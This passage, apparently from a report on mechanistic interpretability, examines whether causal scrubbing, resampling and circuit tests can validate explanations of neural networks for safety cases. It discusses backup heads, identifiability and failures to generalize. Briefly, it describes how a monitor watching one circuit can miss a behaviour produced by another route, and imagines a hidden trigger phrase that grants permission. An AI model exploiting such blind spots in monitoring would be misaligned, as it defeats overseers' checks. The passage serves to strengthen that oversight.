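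Now suppose someone claims that the model outputs its guess in EASY mode but the correct answer in HARD mode. If the correct answer to a HARD input is 1, the algorithm may replace that input with any other for which the hypothesis also gives 1. About half of these are HARD inputs, on which the model outputs "I don't know". The rest are EASY inputs on which the model happens to guess 1, which is right for the original input. The scrubbed model therefore averages 5 points in HARD mode. Its average in EASY mode drops from 0.5 to 0.25, but its overall average is about 2.6, more than ten times that of the real model. The overall score rises because the algorithm chooses replacements for HARD inputs using the correct answers, which the real model doesn't have.

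A researcher is unlikely to propose this explanation in good faith. But an automated search that keeps the best-scoring of many candidates will tend to pick one that exploits flaws in the score.

A simpler kind of test provides some evidence that a wrong explanation can pass. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated the method that Gao and colleagues used to find small circuits in sparse models, but set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their means. He then changed one of the tasks into nonsense. The original task was to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "she", and the new one was to continue it with "when", or with "is" if the name was male. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the real task needed only about 10. The circuit's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how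 the model itself completes such sentences.

Circuits for sensible tasks also had problems. In one, a node responded to female names, but in the intact model it responded to male names. In another, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the text, but in the intact model it focused on the name. Zero ablation is a weaker test than resampling in several ways, and causal scrubbing might have rejected some of these circuits. Drori thinks causal scrubbing is a promising measure of faithfulness but may be too strict.

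### Choosing between two circuits

Even if a single score is hard to interpret, comparing scores might still reliably identify the better of two explanations. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this on circuits. Its hypotheses are simpler than those in causal scrubbing because each specifies only which connections matter (or, in one task, which attention heads), not what information they carry.

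The team studied 14 tasks. Four, including IOI, use pretrained language models whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand. The other ten come from InterpBench, a set of small models built to contain known mechanisms. To score a circuit, the team replaced the signals on every connection outside it and used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much this changed the model's output probabilities on 100 prompts. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

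They then checked each circuit on 100 other prompts by counting how often its answer matched the intact model's, including when the intact model was wrong. For one task, which involves choosing a later year, they counted valid answers instead. They called a pair of circuits misranked when the one with the better KL score did worse on this second check. They compared only circuits of equal size, so a circuit couldn't score better just by keeping more of the model.

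In the first experiment, the team made candidates by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the components in the known circuits with components from outside the circuit, so the results could not be due to a search algorithm. In the second, they used circuits found by four automated methods. On the pretrained models, the score with resampling misranked 13.2% of pairs from the best method and 24.4% from the worst.

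The table combines the four pretrained-model tasks. The last column, calculated from Geng and colleagues' counts, shows how often the preferred circuit was worse by at least five percentage points.

| Source of the circuits | Replacement value | Pairs misranked | Misranked by five points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by the team | Resampled | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| Edited by the team | Mean | 15.5% | 5.9% |
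| Edited by the team | Zero | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| Found by automated methods | Resampled | 18.0% | 0.7% |
| Found by automated methods | Mean | 27.6% | 2.6% |
| Found by automated methods | Zero | 41.2% | 9.5% |

Most of the misrankings under resampling are small. For circuits found by automated methods, the median gap was 0.67 percentage points. The team tested each of the 100 prompts with three different replacements, so on a task with one answer per prompt, that gap is two answers out of 300. Many of the misranked pairs are nearly tied, and a different set of prompts might well reverse their order. A developer who used the score to choose between two circuits would often choose the worse one, but it would seldom be much worse.

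Changing the score did not help. Two other common scores, based on the gap between right and wrong answers, misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of the same pairs. For some pairs, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher.

An important limitation of the second check is that it also uses resampling. When the score does too, both measurements come from the same kind of altered run. They can still disagree, because they use different prompts and count different things. A circuit can shift the model's probabilities a lot without changing its top answer, or shift them slightly and change it. A misranking then shows that two reasonable summaries of one test disagree, but it doesn't show which circuit is closer to the intact model's computation.

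The table also doesn't show that resampling is more trustworthy than the alternatives. It may be, but it has an advantage here because it is compared with itself. If borrowed activations favour the wrong circuit in both measurements, the pair counts as correctly ranked, so the misranking rate could miss the most worrying cases.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. They defend the check by pointing out that the known circuits in InterpBench score at least 97% on it, and that scores generally fall as more of a known circuit is replaced. The check seems less suitable for one of the pretrained models, where the published circuit for completing Python documentation matches the model only 34% of the time.

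### Why the score can favour the wrong circuit

The team attributes this to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and replacing those signals changes the conditions in which the components work. One circuit may be disrupted less than another by the replacements, even if it is worse at reproducing the model's behaviour. Resampling doesn't prevent this, because an activation that is normal for one prompt may be disruptive in another.

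To test this, the team chose 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the automated methods. Each pair had to differ by at least half a percentage point and be misranked on both sets of prompts, which excluded the closest pairs. For each pair, the team put back some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits and checked whether the score now ranked the better circuit higher. They tried up to 50 selections of signals on the first set of prompts, then tested the successful ones on the second.

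This reversed the preference in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that involved resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, typically the outside signals entering a single node, was enough to reverse it.

These results are good evidence that the replaced signals can determine which circuit ranks higher, but weaker evidence that distortion made the original ranking wrong. The search had 50 attempts and needed only one to succeed. Using a second set of prompts guards against a lucky fit to the first, but it doesn't rule out that rankings are easy to reverse in either direction. As Geng and colleagues note, the restored signals may also give a circuit information that it could not have computed itself, so restoration isn't a replacement for the original score.

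### Stricter versions of the test

Cancellation is easy to detect in the examples from Scheurer and colleagues. The table shows the results for several alternatives to the average loss. If the hypothesis were correct, both kinds of change would be zero and even the worst swap would leave the loss unchanged.

| Measurement | First-bit model | Sum with 2 added |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the intact model | 0.5 | 2 |
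| Average loss after swaps | 0.5 | 2 |
| Average size of the change in loss on each run | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average size of the change in output on each run | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average loss if every swap is the worst one permitted | 1 | 3 |

Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs, and researchers at Redwood told them that they had started doing so. This requires more computation, since each input needs many scrubbed runs to give a reliable figure. Changes in loss can also still cancel when the runs for one input are averaged. If the intact model's loss on an input is 2, and the swaps change it to 0 half the time and to 4 the other half, the average is still 2. Comparing the runs one by one avoids this, but it counts every random fluctuation as a fault in the explanation.

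A researcher can measure how much the swaps change the network's outputs, ignoring the correct answers. A commenter on Redwood's work illustrated the advantage with a network that has learned the sine function. If the researcher tests it on data where the correct answer is always zero, the explanation that it computes the cosine could recover 100% of the loss, because both curves are equally far from zero on average. Comparing the outputs directly would reveal the difference.

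Shlegeris objected that this penalises explanations for leaving out harmless noise. Suppose interference adds a random error to each of a network's answers, and a researcher correctly explains everything else. Resampling the interference moves the errors to different inputs, which leaves the average loss about the same but changes many individual outputs. The explanation then looks bad, even though understanding the noise wouldn't help predict how well the network will do on new data. Redwood Research adds that, by this standard, researchers would have to explain the outputs of a network with random weights, which isn't doing anything interesting.

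Another commenter replied that something with no net effect on the tested data could be crucial on other data. A leftover memorised response might look like noise in the test and then ruin the network's performance on other inputs. Shlegeris's argument is reasonable if the aim is to explain average performance, but the leftovers matter more in a safety case, and it may be worth rejecting some good explanations to find them.

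Comparing outputs also can't detect components that cancel inside the network. Suppose a network adds three components that compute sin(x), sin(x) and -sin(x). A hypothesis that includes only the first predicts the output perfectly. Causal scrubbing normally takes the values of the other two from the same other input, so they still cancel after resampling and the hypothesis passes. Sampling them separately would expose the omission.

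If a hypothesis is right, none of the swaps it permits should do any harm, so Shlegeris suggested choosing the permitted swaps that make it look worst. Helpful swaps then can't offset harmful ones, as they did in the two worked examples. But the score is a poorer measure of how wrong a hypothesis is, because one bad combination of swaps can give a nearly correct explanation the same score as a useless one.

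Finding the worst combination is also very hard. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls even the ordinary test impractical for somewhat complicated hypotheses, because the number of paths through a branching network grows exponentially and each path needs its own computation. Redwood's full hypothesis about the parenthesis network combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run. With 1,000 candidates for each input, there would be 10^153 combinations, so a researcher can search for a bad one but can't be sure of having found the worst.

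Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary add whatever detail to the hypothesis changes the score most. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if the original hypothesis and the adversary's addition both permit it. If the score changes a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important.

In the hash-guessing game, the adversary could add that the mode matters. HARD inputs can then replace only other HARD inputs, and the average drops from about 2.6 points to the true 0.25. In the example with two correlated modules, the adversary could require that both take their values from the same input, which restores the error of 2.

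In the XOR example, an adversary who adds that the first bit matters reveals nothing wrong, because every input must then be replaced by itself and the loss stays at 0.5. But if the adversary adds only that the model recognises the input 11, then 01 and 11 are no longer interchangeable, while 00 and 10 still are. The model keeps its errors on the first pair and loses its advantage on the second, so the loss rises to 0.75.

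This scheme had several problems that Redwood hadn't solved. Hypotheses often depend on redrawing the network in a convenient form, and the adversary may need to redraw it in a way that can't be combined with the original. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that contributed most of the ideas behind the proposal, had worked on roughly this problem without solving it. The resulting explanations would probably also be too complicated for people to understand.

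Redwood Research suspects that no efficient method can reject every false explanation. It had hoped for something like the software that checks mathematical proofs, but came to think of explanations as arguments that a later argument can always overturn. On this view, if an explanation survives an adversary's attempts to refute it, that is evidence that it is complete, and a better adversary makes that evidence stronger.

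Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a related idea to a small language model (67 million parameters). They split the model's weights into many simple parts and trained the split so that only a few parts should be needed for any given input. During training, an adversary chose which of the supposedly unneeded parts to remove, wholly or partly, to do as much damage as possible. This method removes parts of the weights, whereas a resampling test borrows activations, but it shows that an adversary can be used on a real language model.

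The adversary needs some restrictions, because with enough freedom it can break even a correct explanation by exploiting random noise on a single input. One solution is to make it use the same removals for a whole batch of inputs. The result also depends on how many steps the adversary has to improve its attack. The split that Bushnaq and colleagues found was fairly robust at about 20 steps, but not at 160.

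## Does a pass show that the model works this way and no other?

A hypothesis that passes a resampling test, and that no adversary can fault, could still describe only one of several mechanisms in the model. When researchers say that a circuit explains a behaviour, they may mean that it is sufficient (it reproduces the behaviour when they replace the rest of the model), necessary (the behaviour fails without it), or the only part of the model that can produce the behaviour. People often conflate these claims, but a pass directly supports only sufficiency.

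### Two parts that do the same job

Suppose the delivery firm adds a surcharge for length alone, and half of its parcels are long. The network has two nodes, P and Q, that each register whether a parcel is long. A researcher finds P and proposes that P alone determines the surcharge.

The network could combine nodes P and Q in different ways. In one version, the final node applies the charge if either P or Q signals "long". In the other, it uses P's signal, and uses Q's only if P gives none. The table shows how often each version would give the correct output after each intervention. Silencing a node means removing its signal, and resampling it means replacing its signal with the one it gives for a random parcel.

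| Intervention | Either node can trigger the charge | Q takes over only if P is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Silence Q | 100% | 100% |
| Silence P | 100% | 100% |
| Silence both | 50% | 50% |
| Resample Q | 75% | 100% |
| Resample P | 75% | 50% |

Silencing Q has no effect on either network, so P is sufficient. But silencing P has no effect either, so P isn't necessary. The researcher has to silence both to find that the network needs at least one of them.

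Resampling exposes the mistake in the first network, because a short parcel sometimes receives Q's "long" signal from another parcel and incurs a charge. If the firm had tested only long parcels, every substituted signal would also have been "long", and the hypothesis would have passed. In the second network, Q has no effect on the final node as long as P is working, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score. That score accurately describes what the network did with those parcels, but if the firm removed P to stop the surcharges, they would continue.

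The second network also shows that "necessary" can mean two things. Resampling P ruins the network's decisions, so they depend on P's information while P is working. But the decisions stay the same when P is silenced, so the network can also work without P. A safety case that describes a component as necessary should specify which meaning it uses.

Barez and colleagues propose simple measures of both properties:

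necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit ablated ÷ intact performance)

sufficiency = performance with everything else ablated ÷ intact performance

They recommend comparing each result with that of random sets of components of the same size, and checking whether ablating the circuit damages unrelated behaviours. A component that the model needs in order to write grammatical English, for example, would look necessary for almost anything. They warn that strict necessity and sufficiency are often hard to achieve because many behaviours have redundant pathways. By their measure, P has a necessity of zero when silenced, even though the second network uses it for every parcel. A low necessity score can therefore mean that a component has a backup, not that it is irrelevant.

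### Backup and inhibitory heads in GPT-2 Small

The second network resembles something researchers found in a real language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, such as completing the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary", to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a group called name movers then copies the remaining name to the output.

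The team measured performance by the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 for the intact model. They then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average on similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This is mean ablation rather than resampling, so it preserved anything those sentences had in common, such as the need for a name to come next. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, which is decent evidence that it is sufficient. However, the team left the model's other main components, its MLP layers, in place throughout. The model could not do the task when they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first, so the 26 heads are sufficient only when those layers are present.

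To test necessity, the team knocked out all three name movers at once. Surprisingly, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over. The team identified eight of these backup name movers. Four already behaved much like name movers before the knockout. The rest were more varied, and two of them, for example, attended to both names equally and copied both. The team suspects that the backups result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

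Wang and colleagues also found two negative name mover heads, which make the model less likely to output whichever name they attend to. The researchers speculate that these heads reduce the model's confidence, which lowers its loss when it is wrong.

As a baseline, the team built a simpler circuit that left out both the backup heads and the negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the intact model's, while the full circuit's was 0.46 away, so the circuit with known parts missing scored better. This is probably because leaving out the negative heads makes up for leaving out helpful ones. A researcher who chose between the two circuits by this score would prefer the one without the negative heads, and would then be unprepared for what happens if further training weakens those heads.

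Wang and colleagues introduced a completeness test to catch such omissions. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared the logit differences. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, the circuit and the model should deteriorate together. In the parcel example, removing P leaves the researcher's explanation with no basis for a decision, while the network still decides correctly using Q.

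When the team removed random sets of heads or whole groups, such as all the name movers, the simpler circuit did badly on this test and the full circuit did well. But 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, too many to test, so the team also used a search that added heads to the removed set one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. For the full circuit, it found sets whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The simpler circuit had similarly large gaps. The full circuit is therefore better than the simpler one but still incomplete, and the team discovered that it was incomplete only by searching for the worst case. The sets involved mixed heads from several groups, and the team couldn't make much sense of them.

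Circuits can also include unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests to published circuits and found that removing 20% of the connections from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model. Wang and colleagues checked for this by testing whether each head mattered in at least one situation. Every head passed, but some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

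### How many explanations fit one network?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a thorough enough search would leave only one valid explanation, using networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standard of validity.

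Their main example is a network that computes XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is 1) using two hidden layers of three neurons each. They extracted every possible circuit, ran each one on its own, and found 85 that made no errors. For each of these, they looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total, not counting those that merely swapped the labels 0 and 1.

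They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for its intermediate steps inside the network. There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. The team tried two algorithms and looked for sets of neurons where interchange interventions always had the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Adding interchange interventions to a resampling test would therefore not necessarily settle which algorithm the network uses.

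Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when the team started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and under 2% had exactly one match for an algorithm. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the effect levelled off after four gates.

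These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two, and so do two copies of the same algorithm in different neurons. The circuit search also removed components instead of resampling them, which is often a weaker test. But neither point accounts for the two different algorithms that both matched perfectly.

The implications for large language models are less clear. These models have far more components, which should allow more explanations, but they also use those components for many more tasks, which may allow fewer. Méloux and colleagues tested one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, though these are parts of valid circuits for the whole network only if the earlier layers also contain a valid circuit. The team accepts that toy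 networks may be unrepresentative, but argues that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show that it does. That seems reasonable, particularly if the explanation will support a safety case.

### A mapping that does the work itself

The number of explanations that fit also depends on how much freedom researchers have in matching an algorithm to a network. A feature may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates between inputs, convert the result back into ordinary activations and finish the run. The map is usually linear, like a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

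Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm that solves a task can be made to fit any network that solves it. The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- For each possible output, every layer has some activation that would produce it.
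- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the correct answers.

Roughly, this works because a flexible enough map can recover the exact input from the activations and compute the algorithm's intermediate steps itself. After a swap, it can produce an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The match is perfect even though the algorithm is in the map rather than the network.

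The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one from data. They used the Pythia family of language models and an algorithm for indirect object identification that first determines the order in which the names appear. Their nonlinear maps achieved 100% accuracy on interchange interventions in models with random weights, which could not do the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps came close to this only once the model was fully trained.

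The learned maps had low accuracy when the team trained them on one set of names and tested them on another. Testing a map on new inputs is therefore one way to detect that the map, rather than the network, is performing the computation. Allowing only linear maps also prevents the trivial result, but this assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some networks store some information nonlinearly, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

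Causal scrubbing doesn't involve a learned map, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But it gives researchers a similar freedom, since they may redraw the network in any form that gives the same outputs on the dataset. In principle, they could replace it with a lookup table of those outputs. The test also checks only which inputs are interchangeable at each node, and Redwood Research acknowledges that this check is not strong enough to rule out all incorrect hypotheses. A pass is more convincing if the researcher redrew the network in a simple way and chose how to do so before seeing the score.

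### Stating the assumptions

If many explanations can pass, a researcher who prefers one of them must be relying on something besides the score. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should say what this is. They take their model from econometrics, where authors who claim that one thing causes another are expected to state the assumptions under which their data would show it. These are called identification assumptions. Lin and Liu want papers on mechanistic interpretability to do five things:

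1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what would follow if the key assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu, who argue that "validation is not identification", list three assumptions of activation patching, the family of methods to which resampling belongs. The circuit must include all the causal pathways, the swaps must not activate parallel pathways that are normally dormant, and the metric must capture the behaviour of interest. A high score does not show that the first two hold, because an effect can travel through a pathway that the researcher hasn't noticed or that the swap has activated.

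To show that the problem is common, they examined ten papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. In eight of them, a score wholly or partly replaced a statement of those assumptions. They report the same absence in another audit of 30 papers, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title, so they could not have known what sections the papers contained. The coders also often disagreed about what counted as stating an assumption. The authors chose the ten papers deliberately and say that neither audit measures how common the problem is in the field.

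Lin and Liu are also a little hard on Wang and colleagues, whose paper is their main example. Wang and colleagues didn't list their assumptions, but they defined completeness, searched for violations and published the ones they found. That is more useful than a numbered list of untested assumptions, and Lin and Liu worry that their own proposal could produce boilerplate.

The proposal suits safety cases well, because a safety case already has to include an argument that links its evidence to its claim. For the parcel network, that argument would have to include the premise that no other node can produce the surcharge. A reviewer who sees that premise can ask whether anyone tried silencing P.

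### When does it matter which explanation is right?

One could reply that a developer needs only an explanation that is good enough for the purpose, not the one true explanation. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. They compare rival explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different quantities but make identical predictions. They also recount a dispute about activation patching in which one group showed that a swap could work by activating a dormant pathway, and so misrepresent the mechanism. The other group responded in part that researchers could still use the resulting explanation to predict and control the model.

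An imperfect explanation can still be useful, as the circuit in GPT-2 Small shows. Since the model seems to find the right name by detecting which one is repeated, Wang and colleagues wrote passages that repeated both. The model then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added another mention of "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. They acknowledge that someone could have come up with these passages without knowing about the circuit. Still, the prediction did not depend on whether the list of heads was complete.

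Two explanations can be the same one in different words. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) suggest treating two explanations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. They estimate equivalence by making variants of each model that should share its explanation and comparing the variants' internal representations. For indirect object identification, equivalence between GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families, even though both can do the task. However, Sun and Toneva made the variants by altering components outside the published circuits, so if a circuit is incomplete, some of its variants may not share the original model's explanation.

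The reply helps a safety argument if all the explanations that pass support the claim the developer wants to make. Suppose the firm needs to show only that its unmodified network doesn't base charges on account number for the kinds of parcels the firm tested. In both the explanation based on P and the one based on Q, the charge depends on length, so the firm doesn't need to choose between them.

The analogy with mechanics fails when a claim covers more than the researcher tested. The two formulations of mechanics predict the same result for every experiment, but two explanations that pass a resampling test need to match only on the inputs and swaps that the researcher tried. They may predict different results on other inputs, and one may include a harmful mechanism that the other leaves out.

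They may also differ on what happens when a developer changes the model. If a safety case claims that a model can no longer do something because the developer removed the responsible circuit, an overlooked backup makes the claim false. A monitor that watches only that circuit could also miss the behaviour if the model produces it by another route. In GPT-2 Small, an explanation of how the model chooses the right name scored within 0.1 of the intact model, yet removing the name movers would have done almost nothing to stop the model from choosing that name.

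## What does a pass say about inputs that were not tested?

A developer who cites a passed test needs to know which inputs the pass covers. The score describes only the kinds of inputs and swaps that the researcher chose. A larger sample of the same kinds makes the score more accurate, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of extending the result to other kinds.

### An average over inputs and swaps

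Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes scores of this kind as an average over two distributions:

score = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

X is an input, I is an intervention such as a swap, and Y is the result of one run, scored from 0 to 1. E means the average over many runs. D is the test distribution, and Π is the distribution of swaps, which covers how many activations the researcher replaces at once and where the replacements come from.

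The choice of D can change the score a lot. Suppose a hypothesis about the parcel network is right about every domestic parcel and wrong about half the foreign ones. It is right 99.5% of the time if 1% of the tested parcels are foreign, but only 75% of the time if half are. In causal scrubbing, D also affects Π, because D supplies the replacement values.

An average over the test distribution is relevant to a safety case if that distribution is a fair sample of the environment the case covers. Dependence on the test distribution becomes a weakness when the environment changes, or when the developer could not sample from it.

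Asiaee's method puts error bars on such a score. Researchers often check the score as they go and stop when it looks good, which makes an ordinary 95% confidence interval too optimistic. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that a researcher can recompute after every run. There is at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average, so the researcher can safely stop at any point. In one version, an imaginary gambler bets repeatedly against each possible value of the average, and the interval excludes any value against which the gambler has multiplied the stake by 20.

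Asiaee tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, after compressing one of its layers from 512 units to 256. Each run started with one image and swapped each of the 256 values, with probability p, for its value on another image. The original network received the matching swap. Fidelity was the share of runs in which the two networks gave the same answer.

With p at 0.1, fidelity was 0.984, and 93 runs were enough to certify that the true figure was at least 0.90. With p at 0.5, fidelity on the same networks and images fell to 0.559. Neither figure is the definitive one, because mild swaps may leave a mistake hidden, while swapping half the values produces a jumble of two digits that the network would never meet in use. Asiaee recommends reporting results for a range of swaps from weak to strong, and a safety case should probably include at least that.

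A score can also have a tight interval and still mean little. Asiaee tested circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small by running the model on a corrupted prompt, restoring the circuit's activations from the clean prompt, and measuring how much of the lost logit difference this recovered. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2%, but three name movers alone recovered 96.4%. Both circuits passed a certified threshold of 95%. The three name movers probably score so high because their clean activations already contain the results of the earlier heads, so restoring them restores the answer however the model computed it. The certificate therefore doesn't show whether anyone understands those earlier steps.

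According to Asiaee, the method certifies an estimate only for a chosen metric and pair of distributions. It does not guarantee that the metric captures the right notion of a mechanism, or that the explanation captures the causal structure researchers care about.

### Features that always coincide

A larger sample can't reveal a mistake if nothing in the dataset would expose it. Suppose the delivery firm now charges for weight alone, and in its records trade customers send only heavy parcels and private customers send only light ones.

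| Parcel | Weight | Account | Over 20 kg? | Trade account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 kg | Trade | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 24 kg | Trade | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 12 kg | Private | No | No |
| 4 | 5 kg | Private | No | No |

A researcher proposes that node B registers whether a parcel weighs more than 20 kg. In fact, B registers whether the account is a trade account. Under the researcher's hypothesis, B's activations can be swapped between parcels 1 and 2, and between parcels 3 and 4. The true hypothesis permits the same swaps, so both get a perfect score. They would still do so on a million more parcels if weight and account type divided those parcels into the same two groups.

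Then a private customer sends a 25 kg parcel. The researcher's explanation predicts a charge, and the network doesn't apply one.

Redwood Research acknowledged this limitation when it published causal scrubbing: two features that are perfectly correlated on the dataset divide it into the same groups, so the test can't distinguish them. It added that the test won't object to such a mix-up if the features are merely highly correlated. The parcel example shows why. Suppose that 1% of heavy parcels come from private accounts and 1% of light ones come from trade accounts. The network now makes the wrong decision about 1% of parcels. Under the researcher's hypothesis, each parcel borrows B's value from another on the same side of 20 kg, and 1% of those are exceptions too. The scrubbed network is therefore also wrong 1% of the time, and the wrong hypothesis still recovers 100% of the loss. The dataset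 now contains the evidence against it, but the average doesn't show it. (Comparing outputs run by run would reveal a change in about 2% of them.)

Adding parcels that break the pattern, such as heavy ones from private accounts, works well once somebody suspects that the account matters. But a real model's inputs have a great many features that might coincide with the proposed one, so it is hard to think of the right one to test.

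Some hypotheses are also so specific that the test has nothing to swap. Redwood gives the example of a hypothesis that allows swaps only between texts with a particular first name at three given positions and a particular last name at three others. Probably only one text on the web fits that description, so it can only be replaced with itself. Continuous features cause a similar problem. If a hypothesis claims that B encodes a parcel's exact weight, and no two parcels weigh exactly the same, B always keeps its own value and that part of the hypothesis passes untested. Redwood had experimented with a generalised version of the algorithm that could also swap inputs with approximately equal values, but had not solved some conceptual problems with it.

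### The same answers by different means

A hypothesis can also be right about every tested output without identifying the method that produces it. Suppose a researcher proposes that part of a network sorts a list of numbers. The network might use mergesort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Or it might use quicksort, which picks one number, puts smaller numbers before it and larger ones after it, and repeats this within each group. The two methods are extensionally equivalent, meaning they give the same output for every list. A hypothesis that treats the whole sorting step as one node passes in either case. To distinguish the methods, the researcher has to break the step into smaller nodes and say what each one computes.

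Which sorting method the network uses may not matter, because both are correct for any list. But researchers can establish extensional equivalence only on a stated set of inputs, usually the test data. The team that built the cancellation examples described earlier illustrated this with a graph that checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y, and the hypothesis that it checks whether x is greater than y. They ran causal scrubbing on numbers from 1 to 9, where the two checks always agree, and the loss was zero. But if x is -1 and y is 2, 1/x is less than 1/y while x is not greater than y, so an engineer who relied on the hypothesis would be wrong about that pair.

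The team concluded that an interpretation should reassure people only as much as the most malicious implementation that fits it would. If a developer shows that part of a model "checks whether the user has permission" on the test data, a reviewer should imagine the worst component that would give the same answers on that data. It might grant permission to anyone who types a phrase that the data doesn't contain. A more specific hypothesis rules out some of these alternatives because it also has to be right about the intermediate steps, but it doesn't rule out those that match at every step on the tested inputs.

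### Do explanations transfer?

These examples show what could go wrong but don't measure how often it does. Redwood Research presents its hypotheses as explanations of behaviour on a dataset, which is a fair defence of the method. But a safety case that relies on an explanation beyond that dataset needs evidence that the explanation still holds there.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified part of a model and checked whether the simplified version still behaved like the original. They did not use resampling, but the logic is similar. If a simplification keeps everything that matters, removing the rest should not change the model's behavior.

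Researchers trained small transformers on strings of brackets with 20 bracket types, nested up to 10 deep. The model had to predict closing brackets that were at least 10 positions away from their opening brackets. The researchers then reduced the keys and queries in the second layer to a few dimensions, fitting the reduction to 1,000 training strings. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns that had appeared in training.

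The original model was still almost perfect on new patterns, but the simplified one often disagreed with it. The team's analysis suggests that the simplification kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the model needed for unfamiliar strings. Anyone who had used the simplified version as the explanation would have underestimated what the model could do.

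In another simplification, the team made the attention head look only at its highest-scoring position. The simplified version closely matched the original on new patterns, but on strings nested more deeply than any in training, it erred in the opposite direction by being slightly more accurate than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. An explanation can therefore pass a test on one kind of new input and fail on another.

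Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, which the models had not seen. The gap was largest when the team simplified what seems to be an induction head. The simplified and original versions then agreed on 75% of repeated words in Java and as few as 61% in another language. The gap was small for characters such as spaces, and the team found no discernible gap for Java code that differed only in being more deeply nested.

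The models were small, and the team simplified only one component at a time. They note that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps, while fitting the simplification to more varied data might reduce some of them. The results show that close agreement on familiar data is a poor guide to whether a particular explanation will transfer, though they don't show that most explanations fail to.

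The same problem affects neuroscience. Friedman and colleagues point out that researchers once studied the retina mainly with simple bars and grids. Using more natural images, researchers later found, for example, cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Experiments with only the simpler images could not have shown what those cells do.

### One circuit on three kinds of prompt

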